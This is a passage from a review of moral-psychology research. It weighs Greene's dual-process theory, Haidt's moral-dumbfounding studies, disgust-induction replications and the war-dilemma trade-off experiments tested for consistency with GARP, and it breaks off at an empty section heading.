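Greene and his allies point to other evidence. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites studies in which people gave more utilitarian answers if they enjoyed effortful thinking, had more working memory, or did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In 2021 Indrajeet Patil and colleagues argued that reasoning supports utilitarian answers across several measures. But these are correlations, and Baron suggests that puzzle scores correlate with utilitarian answers only because open-minded thinkers both do better on the puzzles and give more utilitarian answers. *Bright mind, moral mind?* reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to utilitarian answers.

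Patients with brain damage remain the best evidence for Greene's theory, as Greene says. The finding that they are unusually willing to accept personal harms does not rely on response times or on how researchers label the answers, though it could also fit Bialek and Terbeck's model if the damage weakens emotion. Drug studies are less consistent. Bialek and Terbeck report that blocking emotional responses with a drug made people less willing to sacrifice someone, whereas Greene's theory predicts the opposite.

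There is reasonable evidence that emotional reactions to an act can affect a judgement separately from concern for its consequences. The evidence that utilitarian answers are slower or need more deliberation is much weaker. Researchers have not settled whether people have two processes that each favour a different answer, or one process that combines two kinds of information.

Researchers could test Greene's original theory against Kahane's by repeating Greene's 2008 study with some dilemmas about pushing people and others about lying to prevent a murder. If Greene's theory is right, distraction should slow the utilitarian answer in both kinds of dilemma. If Kahane's is right, distraction should slow the counterintuitive answers, which are approving of the push and refusing to lie.

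Another study could give the CNI dilemmas to patients with ventromedial damage. If they only have a weaker bias against acting, their preference for inaction should fall across all four versions. If they have lost an emotional reaction that supports moral norms, their sensitivity to norms should fall while their sensitivity to consequences stays normal. The second result would show that brain damage can affect sensitivity to norms without affecting sensitivity to consequences, but it would not rule out a single process that combines the two. Six patients, as in the study by Koenigs and colleagues, would be too few to measure this reliably, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their cases.

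## Does reasoning change moral judgements or only defend them?

Haidt claims that people do most of their moral reasoning after they have reached a verdict. He may be right whether one process or two produce moral judgements. If he is, we would expect people to keep a verdict even after someone refutes all their reasons for it, and arguments to change few minds unless they also change how people feel. Disgust at something unrelated might also make people condemn more harshly.

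### Julie and Mark

The best-known evidence for Haidt's view comes from a study that never appeared in a journal. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report from Lund University, describes interviews with about 30 University of Virginia students. In one story the students heard, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

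The students said whether this was OK, and the interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, the interviewer brought up the contraception. If a student mentioned emotional harm, the interviewer replied that nobody in the story had been harmed. At first 20 per cent of the students said the act was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

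Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding, which means keeping a moral judgement without being able to give a reason that one accepts for it. He argues that if reasons had produced the judgement, people would have given it up when they lost the reasons, so he thinks a flash of revulsion produced it. But some of the 68 per cent who still disapproved at the end may have thought their reasons had survived, in which case they were not dumbfounded.

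The course page *Moral Dumbfounding* quotes a later report by Haidt and Björklund in which some people had a second task to do. These people were dumbfounded more often, but they judged the acts the same way and were no easier or harder to persuade. This fits Haidt's view that people need attention to find reasons but not to reach verdicts. It would also fit Pizarro and Bloom's suggestion that people reached the verdict by reasoning long ago and now remember it.

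### Did the students lack reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people who condemn the siblings have good reasons, because they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable its assurances were, from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average). They found it much harder to believe that the relationship would not suffer (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

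The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. None of the 21 changed their verdict. They dropped most of their reasons after the interviewer insisted that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and 15 in all chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. The interviewer pointed this out to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or thought they had to answer as if there were no harm.

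In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for students who really had no reason to disapprove. To qualify, students had to believe that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms somebody. Only 14 of 53 qualified, and ten of them thought that what Julie and Mark did was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four, whose disapproval contradicted their stated beliefs. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, and only one of the original 53 students remained dumbfounded.

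The number is low partly because the method allowed only the 14 who qualified to count as dumbfounded. But the ten who approved are good evidence against Haidt, because they show that most students without a reason to condemn the act did not condemn it.

This does not settle whether the belief in harm came before the moral judgement. Royzman and colleagues accept that some students may have expected harm because they already thought the act was wrong. They reply that a person who sincerely expects harm still has a reason and so is not dumbfounded. This is a fair answer about dumbfounding, but it does not refute Haidt's main claim. If revulsion produces the judgement and the judgement produces the belief in harm, the belief is the kind of after-the-fact reason he describes.

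Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, proposed that people can condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, even if they fully believe the story. We condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely for the same reason, because he might have killed somebody. An interviewer who says that no harm came of what Julie and Mark did has not answered this objection.

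To test the idea, they asked 636 people to judge either a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are first cousins, or a different story about a laboratory assistant who cooks and eats part of a corpse. Some people first read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing, while others read about three irrelevant ways the story could have gone differently, such as the cousins visiting Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is very morally wrong, reading about the possible harms raised the average rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibal.

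So thinking about risk can make people judge more harshly, though only a little. The experiment does not show that risk was their original reason for condemning the acts. In another experiment by Stanley and colleagues, judgements of the cousins correlated at 0.61 with how risky people thought the act was, but at 0.80 with how disgusted they felt. These correlations can't establish cause and effect, but they give no reason to prefer risk to disgust as the explanation.

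### What the replications found

*Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) was the first direct replication of the original interviews. Across four stories, participants admitted to having no reason for their judgement 17 per cent of the time, and gave only an unsupported declaration such as "it's just wrong" another 9 per cent of the time. When a computer replaced the interviewer, 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample admitted to having no reason.

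McHugh, McGann and colleagues answered Royzman in *Reasons or rationalizations*. They objected that accepting a reason when somebody offers it does not show that the reason produced your judgement. Suppose Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. A friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded. Pat agrees that this supports his decision, but it did not cause it.

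They therefore asked people to write down their own reasons as soon as they had judged the story. In their largest study, 502 people read about Julie and Mark and some counterarguments, and then chose between saying that there was nothing wrong, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of one. The share who couldn't think of a reason depended on whom the researchers excluded for having one:

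| Who was excluded | People left | Could not think of a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 (18%) |
| Anyone who accepted a reason about harm or norms when asked | 84 | 9 (11%) |
| Only people who had also written that reason themselves | 294 | 52 (18%) |
| As in the row above, but a reason about harm counted only if they also condemned boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general | 345 | 69 (20%) |

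The second row uses Royzman's rule, which probably excludes too many people. Of the 125 who saw nothing wrong with the act, 66 had accepted one of the reasons for condemning it, so accepting a reason does not always lead to condemnation. The rule about boxing excludes too few. Someone can worry about damage to a family without objecting to two adults hitting each other for sport, and McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may have narrower principles about harm.

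Dumbfounding also occurs outside Western student samples. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that about half of their Chinese participants and about half of their Indian participants admitted to having no reason for at least one of four judgements. For the incest story alone, the rates were 17 and 18 per cent.

In the footbridge case, 21 per cent of the Chinese participants and 26 per cent of the Indian ones said that pushing the man was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. This is odd, because the obvious reason is that he dies. Perhaps the counterarguments had convinced them that this reason wasn't good enough, or perhaps some people just picked the easiest option. Either way, people who chose this answer may have had a reason.

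Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the usual retelling implies. Between a tenth and a fifth of people will admit that they cannot justify their verdict on Julie and Mark, and some of those may have reasons that they can't put into words. *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) found experimentally that people's judgements of harmful acts followed three principles: harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it, and harming someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect. When people explained their judgements, they generally mentioned the first two principles but not the third. Dumbfounded people could likewise be following a rule they can't state, as Mikhail would expect, so their failure to give a reason does not show that emotion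 produced the verdict.

### Inducing disgust

If feelings produce moral judgements, researchers should be able to change the judgements by changing the feelings. Incest is a poor test, because whatever makes it disgusting may also make it seem wrong. Several experimenters therefore tried to produce disgust unrelated to the act being judged.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". They judged misdeeds more harshly when the description included their word. Some even disapproved of Dan, a student council representative who tries to choose discussion topics that will interest both students and professors, and one participant explained that Dan seemed to be up to something.

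Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) used more ordinary methods, such as releasing a foul-smelling spray near participants or seating them at a filthy desk. They too reported harsher judgements, though in some experiments only among people who pay close attention to their bodily sensations. Kendall Eskine and colleagues (2011) gave 57 people a bitter, sweet or neutral drink, and those given the bitter drink judged most harshly.

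In 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 studies of this kind, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means a random disgusted person would judge more harshly than a random person from the comparison group about 53 times in 100. Researchers also seemed to have been less likely to publish studies that found no effect. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, their estimate fell to −0.01, or about zero. They thought even 0.11 was best read as an upper limit, because many of the studies had other flaws.

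Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to work best, so the bitter drink was a good candidate for a replication. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) combined 11 repetitions of Eskine's experiment, which had 1,137 participants in all, about twenty times as many as the original. The average effect was much smaller than in the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These failures have removed the most direct experimental support for the idea that disgust makes people condemn. They matter less for the rest of Haidt's model, which is about intuitions in general and doesn't require an unrelated bad smell to affect moral judgements. Disgust at the act itself might still matter, but in Royzman's third study it no longer detectably predicted students' disapproval once the researchers controlled for whether the students thought the siblings' relationship would suffer.

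### Changing minds by argument

People who condemn Julie and Mark do not often change their minds when someone argues with them. In the study of 502 people, 42 changed their answer after the counterarguments, and most moved into or out of a neutral position. Only five switched from "wrong" to "right". Stanley and colleagues also cite one of Stanley's earlier experiments, in which people read reasons for and against their decision in a moral dilemma. Participants rarely changed their minds and tended to become more confident in their decision.

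The counterarguments in such studies may not be very good. Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene (2012) told people the story of Julie and Mark and gave them either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that people evolved a disgust at incest because inbreeding produces unhealthy children, so disgust is not a good reason to condemn a couple who used contraception. The weak argument was that when siblings make love, there is more love in the world.

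When people answered straight away, it made little difference which argument they had read. When they had to wait two minutes first, those who had read the strong argument found the act more acceptable than those who had read the weak one. Haidt describes this result in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) and accepts that the delay gave people a chance to think for themselves.

In Haidt's model, though, arguments persuade people by triggering new intuitions, and it is hard to say what intuition a point about inbreeding would trigger, or why this should take two minutes. Fading revulsion doesn't easily explain the result either, because revulsion should have faded just as much during the wait for people who had read the weak argument. The experiment was fairly small and used one story, but it is among the best evidence that people can overcome a strong feeling by reasoning.

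Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) weakened people's agreement with a moral principle by showing them a counterexample. Their participants mostly agreed that in matters of life and death, people should do whatever saves the most lives. They then read about a surgeon who could save several patients by killing one healthy person for his organs, and nearly everyone said the surgeon should not do it. Afterwards they agreed less strongly with the principle, and the change lasted at least several hours.

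In this experiment, people made their moral views more consistent without anyone pointing out the contradiction. A rationalist can say that a good reasoner should revise a principle after a counterexample. Haidt can reply that the participants kept their intuition about the surgeon and changed the principle to suit it. Both are right. The experiment shows that reasoning can change a general moral belief, but it doesn't show that reasoning can overturn a strong intuition about a case.

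Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether arguments could change what people do. They divided 1,332 students in large philosophy classes into two groups, one studying the ethics of eating meat and the other charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the group that studied eating meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the group that studied charitable giving.

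The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent in the group that had studied meat and stayed the same in the other. A wish to please the teacher could explain the students' questionnaire answers, but it is less likely to have affected what they bought to eat.

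It was unclear which part of the teaching had worked. In a follow-up that the three published in 2021, all the students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched footage of factory farms. The share who thought that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent to 54 per cent. The footage made no detectable difference to this rise, though it may have affected what students bought. If opinions changed mainly because students pictured suffering animals, the footage should have helped, so this result favours the argument as the explanation. But every student also spent 50 minutes talking with classmates and a teaching assistant, and Haidt expects people to pick up moral views from those they talk to.

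### Defending answers they never gave

Some of the clearest evidence of after-the-fact reasoning comes from an experiment that used a magic trick. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) asked people to rate how much they agreed with 12 moral statements on a clipboard. When participants turned the page, a hidden patch of glue replaced two of the statements with their opposites but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that it is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that it is permissible. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

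Failing to notice such a switch is called choice blindness, and 69 per cent of the participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Many then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. These arguments cannot have produced the original answers, so a fluent defence of a moral view is poor evidence that someone reached it by reasoning.

The result is also a problem for Haidt's model. If people have quick, automatic intuitions about such statements, the reversed ones should have felt wrong immediately. *Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices?* describes an attempt to resolve this. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong, and later reread some of the descriptions with the opposite of their answer attached. Half saw the false answer while reading and half saw it only afterwards. On Haidt's model, the second group should have rejected the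 false answer more often, because they had time to form their intuition again before seeing it. The researchers found no difference between the groups.

Perhaps many people have no firm intuition about abstract moral statements and work out what they think from what they appear to have said. If so, choice blindness supports Haidt's claim that people invent reasons, but it also suggests that some moral answers do not rest on a strong intuition.

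### What would separate the two views

Haidt can fit almost all of these results into his model by counting arguments that change minds as reasoned persuasion and discussion classes as social persuasion. Rationalists are just as flexible, since they can treat a quick verdict as the product of earlier reasoning, and a missing reason as one that the person can't put into words. More evidence that arguments sometimes persuade people will therefore not settle much.

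Tracking feelings and verdicts together would be more useful. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Paxton and colleagues and ask people how disgusted they are before and after they think about the argument. If people become more accepting only when their disgust fades or sympathy replaces it, this would support Haidt's view. If they are just as disgusted as before but accept the act anyway, they have reasoned their way to a judgement against their feelings, which Haidt thinks is rare.

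Researchers could also vary who gives the argument. Haidt would expect a weak argument from a friend to be more persuasive than a strong one from someone the listener dislikes, whereas a rationalist would expect the strength of the argument to matter more. People might have good reasons to trust a friend's judgement, so the speakers should be equally well informed.

Researchers could test whether beliefs about harm come before the verdict or after it by changing the story so that Julie and Mark die in a car crash the next morning, having told nobody. Readers could then believe that the relationship did not suffer later and that no relative ever found out. If an expectation of actual harm produced the condemnation, it should fall sharply among people who find this version convincing. If the verdict came first, they should condemn the act as strongly as before and look for some other harm.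 Researchers would still have to ask about risk, because someone who condemns the drunk driver for taking a risk can consistently condemn Julie and Mark for the same reason, even in this version.

None of these experiments would show how often people reason alone in ordinary life, which is the main disagreement between Haidt and critics such as Pizarro and Bloom. To measure this, researchers could prompt people by phone over several weeks to ask whether they had changed their mind about anything moral and whether they had talked to anybody about it first. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues used phone prompts in 2014 to record the moral acts people noticed in daily life, so the method is practical. The prompts should ask for moral judgements as people make them, since people asked weeks later why they changed their mind may well make up a reason.

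## Do people weigh conflicting values consistently?

We can't learn much about whether someone is consistent from their answers to two trolley problems, because the two cases may differ in a way that matters. A better test would ask the same person to choose many times between the same two goods, changing only how much of each is at stake. It would also include intermediate options, because someone who can only push or not push can't show that both values count for her.

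Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. Their results are the strongest evidence that people weigh conflicting moral values in an orderly way.

### A system for making trade-offs

Guzmán and colleagues illustrate their theory with a forager who has caught too few fish to feed his children and his sick brother. His neighbour has plenty of smoked fish but gives him much less than he asked for. Stealing from her would be wrong, and so would neglecting his brother, but he can compromise by taking only some of her fish. He may feel that it is right to steal three of her ten remaining fish. Taking all ten might feel right if his brother were about to die, and taking none might feel right if his brother only had a cold.

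They propose that people have a moral trade-off system, which does three things:

1. It weighs the conflicting values and builds a rightness function, a ranking of possible outcomes by how morally right they seem, expressed as numbers. The ranking covers every outcome the person can imagine, including ones he cannot bring about.
2. It works out which options are feasible.
3. It picks the feasible option with the highest number. The person simply feels that this option is the most right.

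The person is unaware of any of these steps, just as he is unaware of how his brain turns light into a picture of a room. Reasoning can still affect the result. For example, if the forager remembers that he was generous to his neighbour last week, he may see her refusal differently and give her interests less weight.

### Demands that allow no compromise

Cushman and Greene argued in 2012 that moral conflicts differ from other conflicts between motives. Someone who wants both to save money and to eat well can settle for a mid-priced restaurant. But if the horror of killing an innocent person is one of Greene's alarm-like emotions, people cannot trade it off against anything else. They wrote that dilemmas become intractable when people experience the conflicting responses "as absolute demands, rather than fungible preferences".

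Guzmán and colleagues call this the non-negotiability hypothesis. It predicts that people will not compromise even when they can. A compromise that kills a few innocent people still violates the demand not to kill, so it sets off the alarm. The calculation doesn't favor it either, because another option saves more lives. Cushman and Greene admitted the idea was speculative and said somebody should test it.

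Other psychologists have proposed similar limits on weighing. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compares Guzmán's model with Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca's theory of "protected values", which work like vetoes, and with Philip Tetlock's research on trade-offs that people think it wrong even to consider. Frequent, orderly compromises would therefore be a problem for these theories as well as Greene's, at least in the situations where people make them.

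### The war dilemma

In the war dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B, whose rulers started the war. If A fights only with conventional weapons, the war will drag on and many soldiers on both sides will die, but almost no civilians. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die but B will surrender sooner. A can also combine the two approaches.

In one scenario, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs. Sacrificing 4 million civilians would save all the soldiers, and sacrificing fewer would save some. Participants were asked to choose, from five combinations of dead soldiers and dead civilians, the one they felt was morally right, even if they thought a different one was right. Sacrificing all 4 million civilians is the utilitarian answer because it leads to the fewest deaths, and sacrificing none is the deontological one. The other three options are compromises.

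The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016 and paid them a dollar each. Everyone judged 21 scenarios, in which between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Fifteen of the scenarios included compromises, while the other six offered only the two extremes.

Everyone went through the 21 scenarios twice, with a different framing each time. In the baseline framing, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, 845 people were told that the civilians had supported the war, and the other 900 were told that the soldiers were volunteers.

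### How choices can contradict each other

Guzmán and colleagues tested consistency with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, which economists use to check whether a series of choices could come from maximising one ranking. Two of their scenarios show how it works. Each option is written as (civilians spared, soldiers saved), in millions:

- In the first scenario, the options are (3,0), (2,2), (1,4) and (0,6).
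- In the second, they are (2,0), (1,3) and (0,7).

Suppose a woman picks (0,6) in the first scenario and (1,3) in the second.

1. She picked (0,6) when (1,4) was available, so (0,6) seems at least as right to her as (1,4).
2. (1,4) is better than (1,3), because it spares as many civilians and saves a million more soldiers. So (0,6) must seem more right to her than (1,3).
3. She picked (1,3) when (0,7) was available, so (1,3) seems at least as right to her as (0,7).
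4. (0,7) is better than (0,6), because it also saves a million more soldiers and spares as many civilians. So (1,3) must seem more right to her than (0,6).

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other, which is a GARP violation. If saving more people is always better, no single ranking can explain both of her choices, even though no scenario offered her a direct choice between (0,6) and (1,3).

Longer chains can also end in a contradiction. In an example from Guzmán and colleagues, three choices produce a circle of five outcomes, each at least as right as the next. They count 15 violations, one for each pair of outcomes in the circle and one for each outcome that the choices imply is better than itself. A person could make up to 152 violations over the 21 scenarios, and a single careless click can cause several.

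Satisfying GARP does not require any particular moral view. Someone who always spares every civilian passes, and so does someone who always minimises deaths. Even a person who alternates between these extremes can pass. If she values one civilian's life as much as three soldiers' lives, she should sacrifice all the civilians when each death saves more than three soldiers, and none of them when it saves fewer. She would seem to switch between utilitarian and deontological thinking, but she is applying the same weights throughout.

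### What people chose

Seventy-one per cent of people compromised in at least one of the two framings. Those who compromised usually did so repeatedly, in an average of 8.8 of the 15 scenarios that allowed it, so most of these choices cannot have been slips. People also tended to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers.

Most people made no GARP violations (71 per cent in the baseline framing and 77 or 78 per cent in the other two). The table compares people's baseline answers with those of simulated agents.

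| Who made the choices | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Agents choosing at random | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Agents that only respond to incentives | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Consistent agents with one random mistake | 39% | 76% | 1 |
| Dual-process agents with random compromises | 39% | 62% | 3 |

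The first row slightly overstates consistency, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times passes automatically. The people who compromised are a better test. Between 58 and 64 per cent of them made no violations, depending on the framing, and about nine in ten made seven or fewer.

The agents that only respond to incentives show how hard it is to be consistent. To create each one, the researchers took its answer to every scenario from a randomly chosen participant. As a group, these agents therefore save more soldiers when civilian deaths save more, as people do. But each agent combines different people's answers, and the agents made a median of 45 violations in the baseline framing and 36 or 38 in the others. So each participant had a fairly stable way of trading civilians against soldiers, rather than just following a general tendency that they all shared.

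Their answers also changed sensibly with consent. For example, it would be odd to spare more civilians when they had supported the war than when they had opposed it, or to save more soldiers when they had volunteered than when they were conscripts. In 21 pairs of scenarios, 69 per cent of people never made such a choice, compared with less than 1 per cent of the simulated agents. However, people read in the instructions for the second framing that only the civilians' or soldiers' attitude had changed, which may have prompted some of them to adjust their answers in the expected direction.

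### Could a dual-process theory explain this?

Greene's theory does not specify how his two processes would respond to changing numbers, so Guzmán and colleagues had to make their own assumptions to simulate it. They started with the answers of real participants who had chosen only extreme options and had never violated GARP. They then replaced some of these answers with randomly chosen compromises, as if the person had clicked the wrong option. They matched the number of replacements to how often people really compromised.

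The difference between people and simulated agents was clearest among those who compromised six or seven times, because random choices produce the most violations in this group. In the baseline framing, 90 per cent of the people in the group made seven or fewer violations, compared with only 27 per cent of the agents. This is strong evidence that people meant to compromise. It is less useful for testing a dual-process theory in which people compromise on purpose, because the agents were designed to compromise at random.

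Greene responded in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can...* (2023), arguing mainly that his theory allows compromises. He cited his research with Amitai Shenhav on how people combine emotional reactions with an assessment of the consequences. If people can combine the two, they should sometimes reach a compromise.

Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answered that Greene's letter missed their central point. They had shown that people's compromises were both common and consistent with each other, and they argued that no version of Greene's theory explains this consistency. The paper on combining emotions and consequences never discusses compromises and does not say how many civilians a person should be willing to sacrifice. They also pointed out that Greene had described the alarm as something people cannot weigh, and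 had asked for the test they then ran.

Cosmides and colleagues are right that most people did not experience the ban on killing civilians as absolute, since they traded civilian lives for soldiers' lives. They are also right that a theory gets little credit for a result it did not predict. But GARP tests only whether people's final choices are consistent, not where the weights behind them come from. People might give weight to civilians because bombing them is horrifying, and to soldiers because they have counted the dead. If they then combined the two weights in the same way each time, their choices would satisfy GARP even though the weights came from different processes.

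Greene could also say that the war dilemma is a poor test of his proposed emotional alarm, which responds most strongly to personal force. Nobody in the dilemma pushes anyone, and the participants judge what a foreign country should do. Guzmán and colleagues expected a strong reaction anyway, because the harm to civilians is avoidable and is a means to an end, and because the bombing of cities in the Second World War caused moral outrage. But if people felt no alarm, Greene's theory suggests they would minimise deaths by sacrificing all the civilians. Most did not, so Greene would have to accept that they felt some other reluctance, which they could weigh against the soldiers' lives.

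A graded version of the footbridge case would be a fairer test. Suppose four large men stand on the bridge, and each one the bystander pushes off slows the trolley enough to save three more people on the track. People are asked how many men he should push. If the demand not to push is absolute, they should answer none or, if they override the demand, all four. If they weigh the demand against the lives, many should answer one or two.

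Guzmán and colleagues argue that people cannot have reached consistent compromises by conscious reasoning. The scenarios contain 29 outcomes, so a person trying not to contradict herself would have to track up to 435 comparisons. They conclude that no inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

This conclusion is too strong. Someone who always picks the middle option, or the one of the two middle options that saves more soldiers when the number of options is even, makes no violations in the 21 scenarios. Her choices fit a ranking that multiplies civilians spared by soldiers saved, but she doesn't need to know that. This rule cannot explain the overall results, because the numbers and consent tended to affect people's choices more than it allows. Still, some of the consistent compromisers may have followed a rule this simple, consciously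 or not.

Greene gave up the contrast between fast and slow processes later in 2023, so the argument about conscious reasoning also matters less to him now. He could now accept that people compare lives quickly and without much effort.

### A different ranking for each framing

To find out how much weight people gave to each group, Guzmán and colleagues fitted a rightness function to the average answers. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

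$$v(c,s) = \sqrt{\alpha c} + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)s}$$

Here $c$ is the number of civilians spared, $s$ is the number of soldiers saved, and $\alpha$ is the weight on civilians. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, both groups count equally. Because of the square roots, each additional life saved in a group adds less than the one before, so the best option is usually a compromise.

The weight on civilians varied greatly with consent. The last two columns of the table show the choice the function implies when sacrificing 3 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers.

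| Framing | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war, soldiers are conscripts | 0.49 | 1.0 million | 4.1 million |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers are conscripts | 0.61 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Civilians opposed the war, soldiers are volunteers | 0.80 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |

These weights are averages and may not describe any actual person. If half the participants had spared every civilian and the other half had saved every soldier, the average would look like a compromise even though no participant had compromised.

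The first row also shows that consistency is a modest standard. Civilians and soldiers count almost equally in that row, yet about 4 million people die. Sacrificing all the civilians would have limited the deaths to 3 million. A utilitarian would call this a serious mistake, but it doesn't violate GARP.

Few people would call it inconsistent to give less weight to soldiers who chose to fight. But the change limits what we can learn from the experiment about a person's values. The same weights explain nearly all of a typical person's choices within one framing, but no longer predict her choices well when the framing changes. Guzmán and colleagues accept this and had predicted it, because they describe rightness functions as temporary representations that people construct for a particular situation and then lose. Of the 78 per cent of people whose answers changed between framings, about half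 made no violations in either framing, which suggests that they used two different rankings and applied each consistently.

A more general ranking that includes consent might explain both. For example, a person might always give a volunteer soldier half the weight of a conscript. The experiment cannot show whether such a ranking exists, because it varied consent in only one group at a time and didn't vary anything else about the people at risk. To find out, researchers would have to estimate someone's weights in several situations and use them to predict her choices in a new one, such as a war in which the civilians support the fighting and the soldiers are volunteers.

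### What counts as the same choice

GARP can also miss a reversal that many people would call inconsistent. Participants saw how many people would die, but the researchers converted each option into lives saved, out of the number at risk in that scenario. Two of the scenarios both include these options:

- 1 million civilians and 5 million soldiers die
- 2 million civilians and 3 million soldiers die

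One scenario puts 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at risk, and the other puts 3 million civilians and 7 million soldiers at risk. A person can choose the second option in the first scenario and the first option in the second scenario without violating the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), because the same deaths correspond to different numbers of lives saved. She has contradicted herself if only the final death toll matters, but she may not have if the number of people she could have saved matters too. So even a mathematical test of consistency depends on a moral premise about which outcomes are the same.

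The way researchers ask people to respond also affects how they weigh values, apart from any effect of irrelevant wording. Guzmán and colleagues always asked people to choose. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, ran three studies with a total of 500 people, in which one treatment was more effective and another gave patients a better quality of life. People gave effectiveness more priority when they filled in a missing value to make two treatments equally good than when they chose between treatments or rated them. They also gave it more priority when they judged treatments together rather than one after another.

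*Moral preference reversals* (2024) similarly finds that moral judgements can reverse completely from one task to another, and argues that people sometimes construct them on the spot. This fits the idea of temporary rightness functions, but it makes a person's ranking harder to discover. Someone's choices and ratings could each be perfectly consistent and still imply different rankings.

### One dilemma about imaginary deaths

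A later experiment suggests that people's trade-offs in the war dilemma are also easy to influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave 62 American military cadets a single scenario with five options. The cadets had spent three months working with either a human or a robot adviser. At first, 61 per cent chose a compromise, which is some evidence that compromises are common. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the cadets changed their answers. When the adviser next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Human and robot advisers had about the same effect.

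Tossell and colleagues used only one scenario, so they could not test GARP. The changes are compatible with Guzmán's model, in which arguments can alter the weights. But if a sentence of advice can alter them, a ranking that explains 21 choices in one sitting may not explain choices made in the next. Guzmán and colleagues did not check this, because no participant judged the same scenarios in the same framing twice.

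The war dilemma is also unusually easy to treat as a trade-off, because both goods consist of lives and the exact numbers are given. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* objects that real situations rarely come with clear death tolls, so we don't know how far people make such trade-offs in ordinary life. The forager, for instance, would have to compare his brother's health with his neighbour's claim to her fish without knowing how many days of illness each fish would prevent. The experiment by Ahluwalia-McMeddes and colleagues shows that people can quickly rank values as different as care and purity, but it did not test whether their choices satisfy GARP.

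Finally, the choices were hypothetical. Participants spent about 15 minutes deciding the fate of millions of people in imaginary countries. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that a judgement about what is right influences behaviour without determining it. The forager may feel that taking three fish is right and then take five because he is hungry. Researchers could test real trade-offs by letting people divide actual donations between two charities, varying how much each dollar buys from one decision to the next. They could then count GARP violations as before, and repeat the test with the same people a month later.

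## How far judgements shift with wording, order and time

Most people who took the war dilemma weighed soldiers against civilians consistently, but they answered in one sitting, with each scenario worded in the same way. In other experiments, people's answers often change with details that should not affect a moral verdict, such as the wording of a case or which of two cases comes first.

### Lives saved and lives lost

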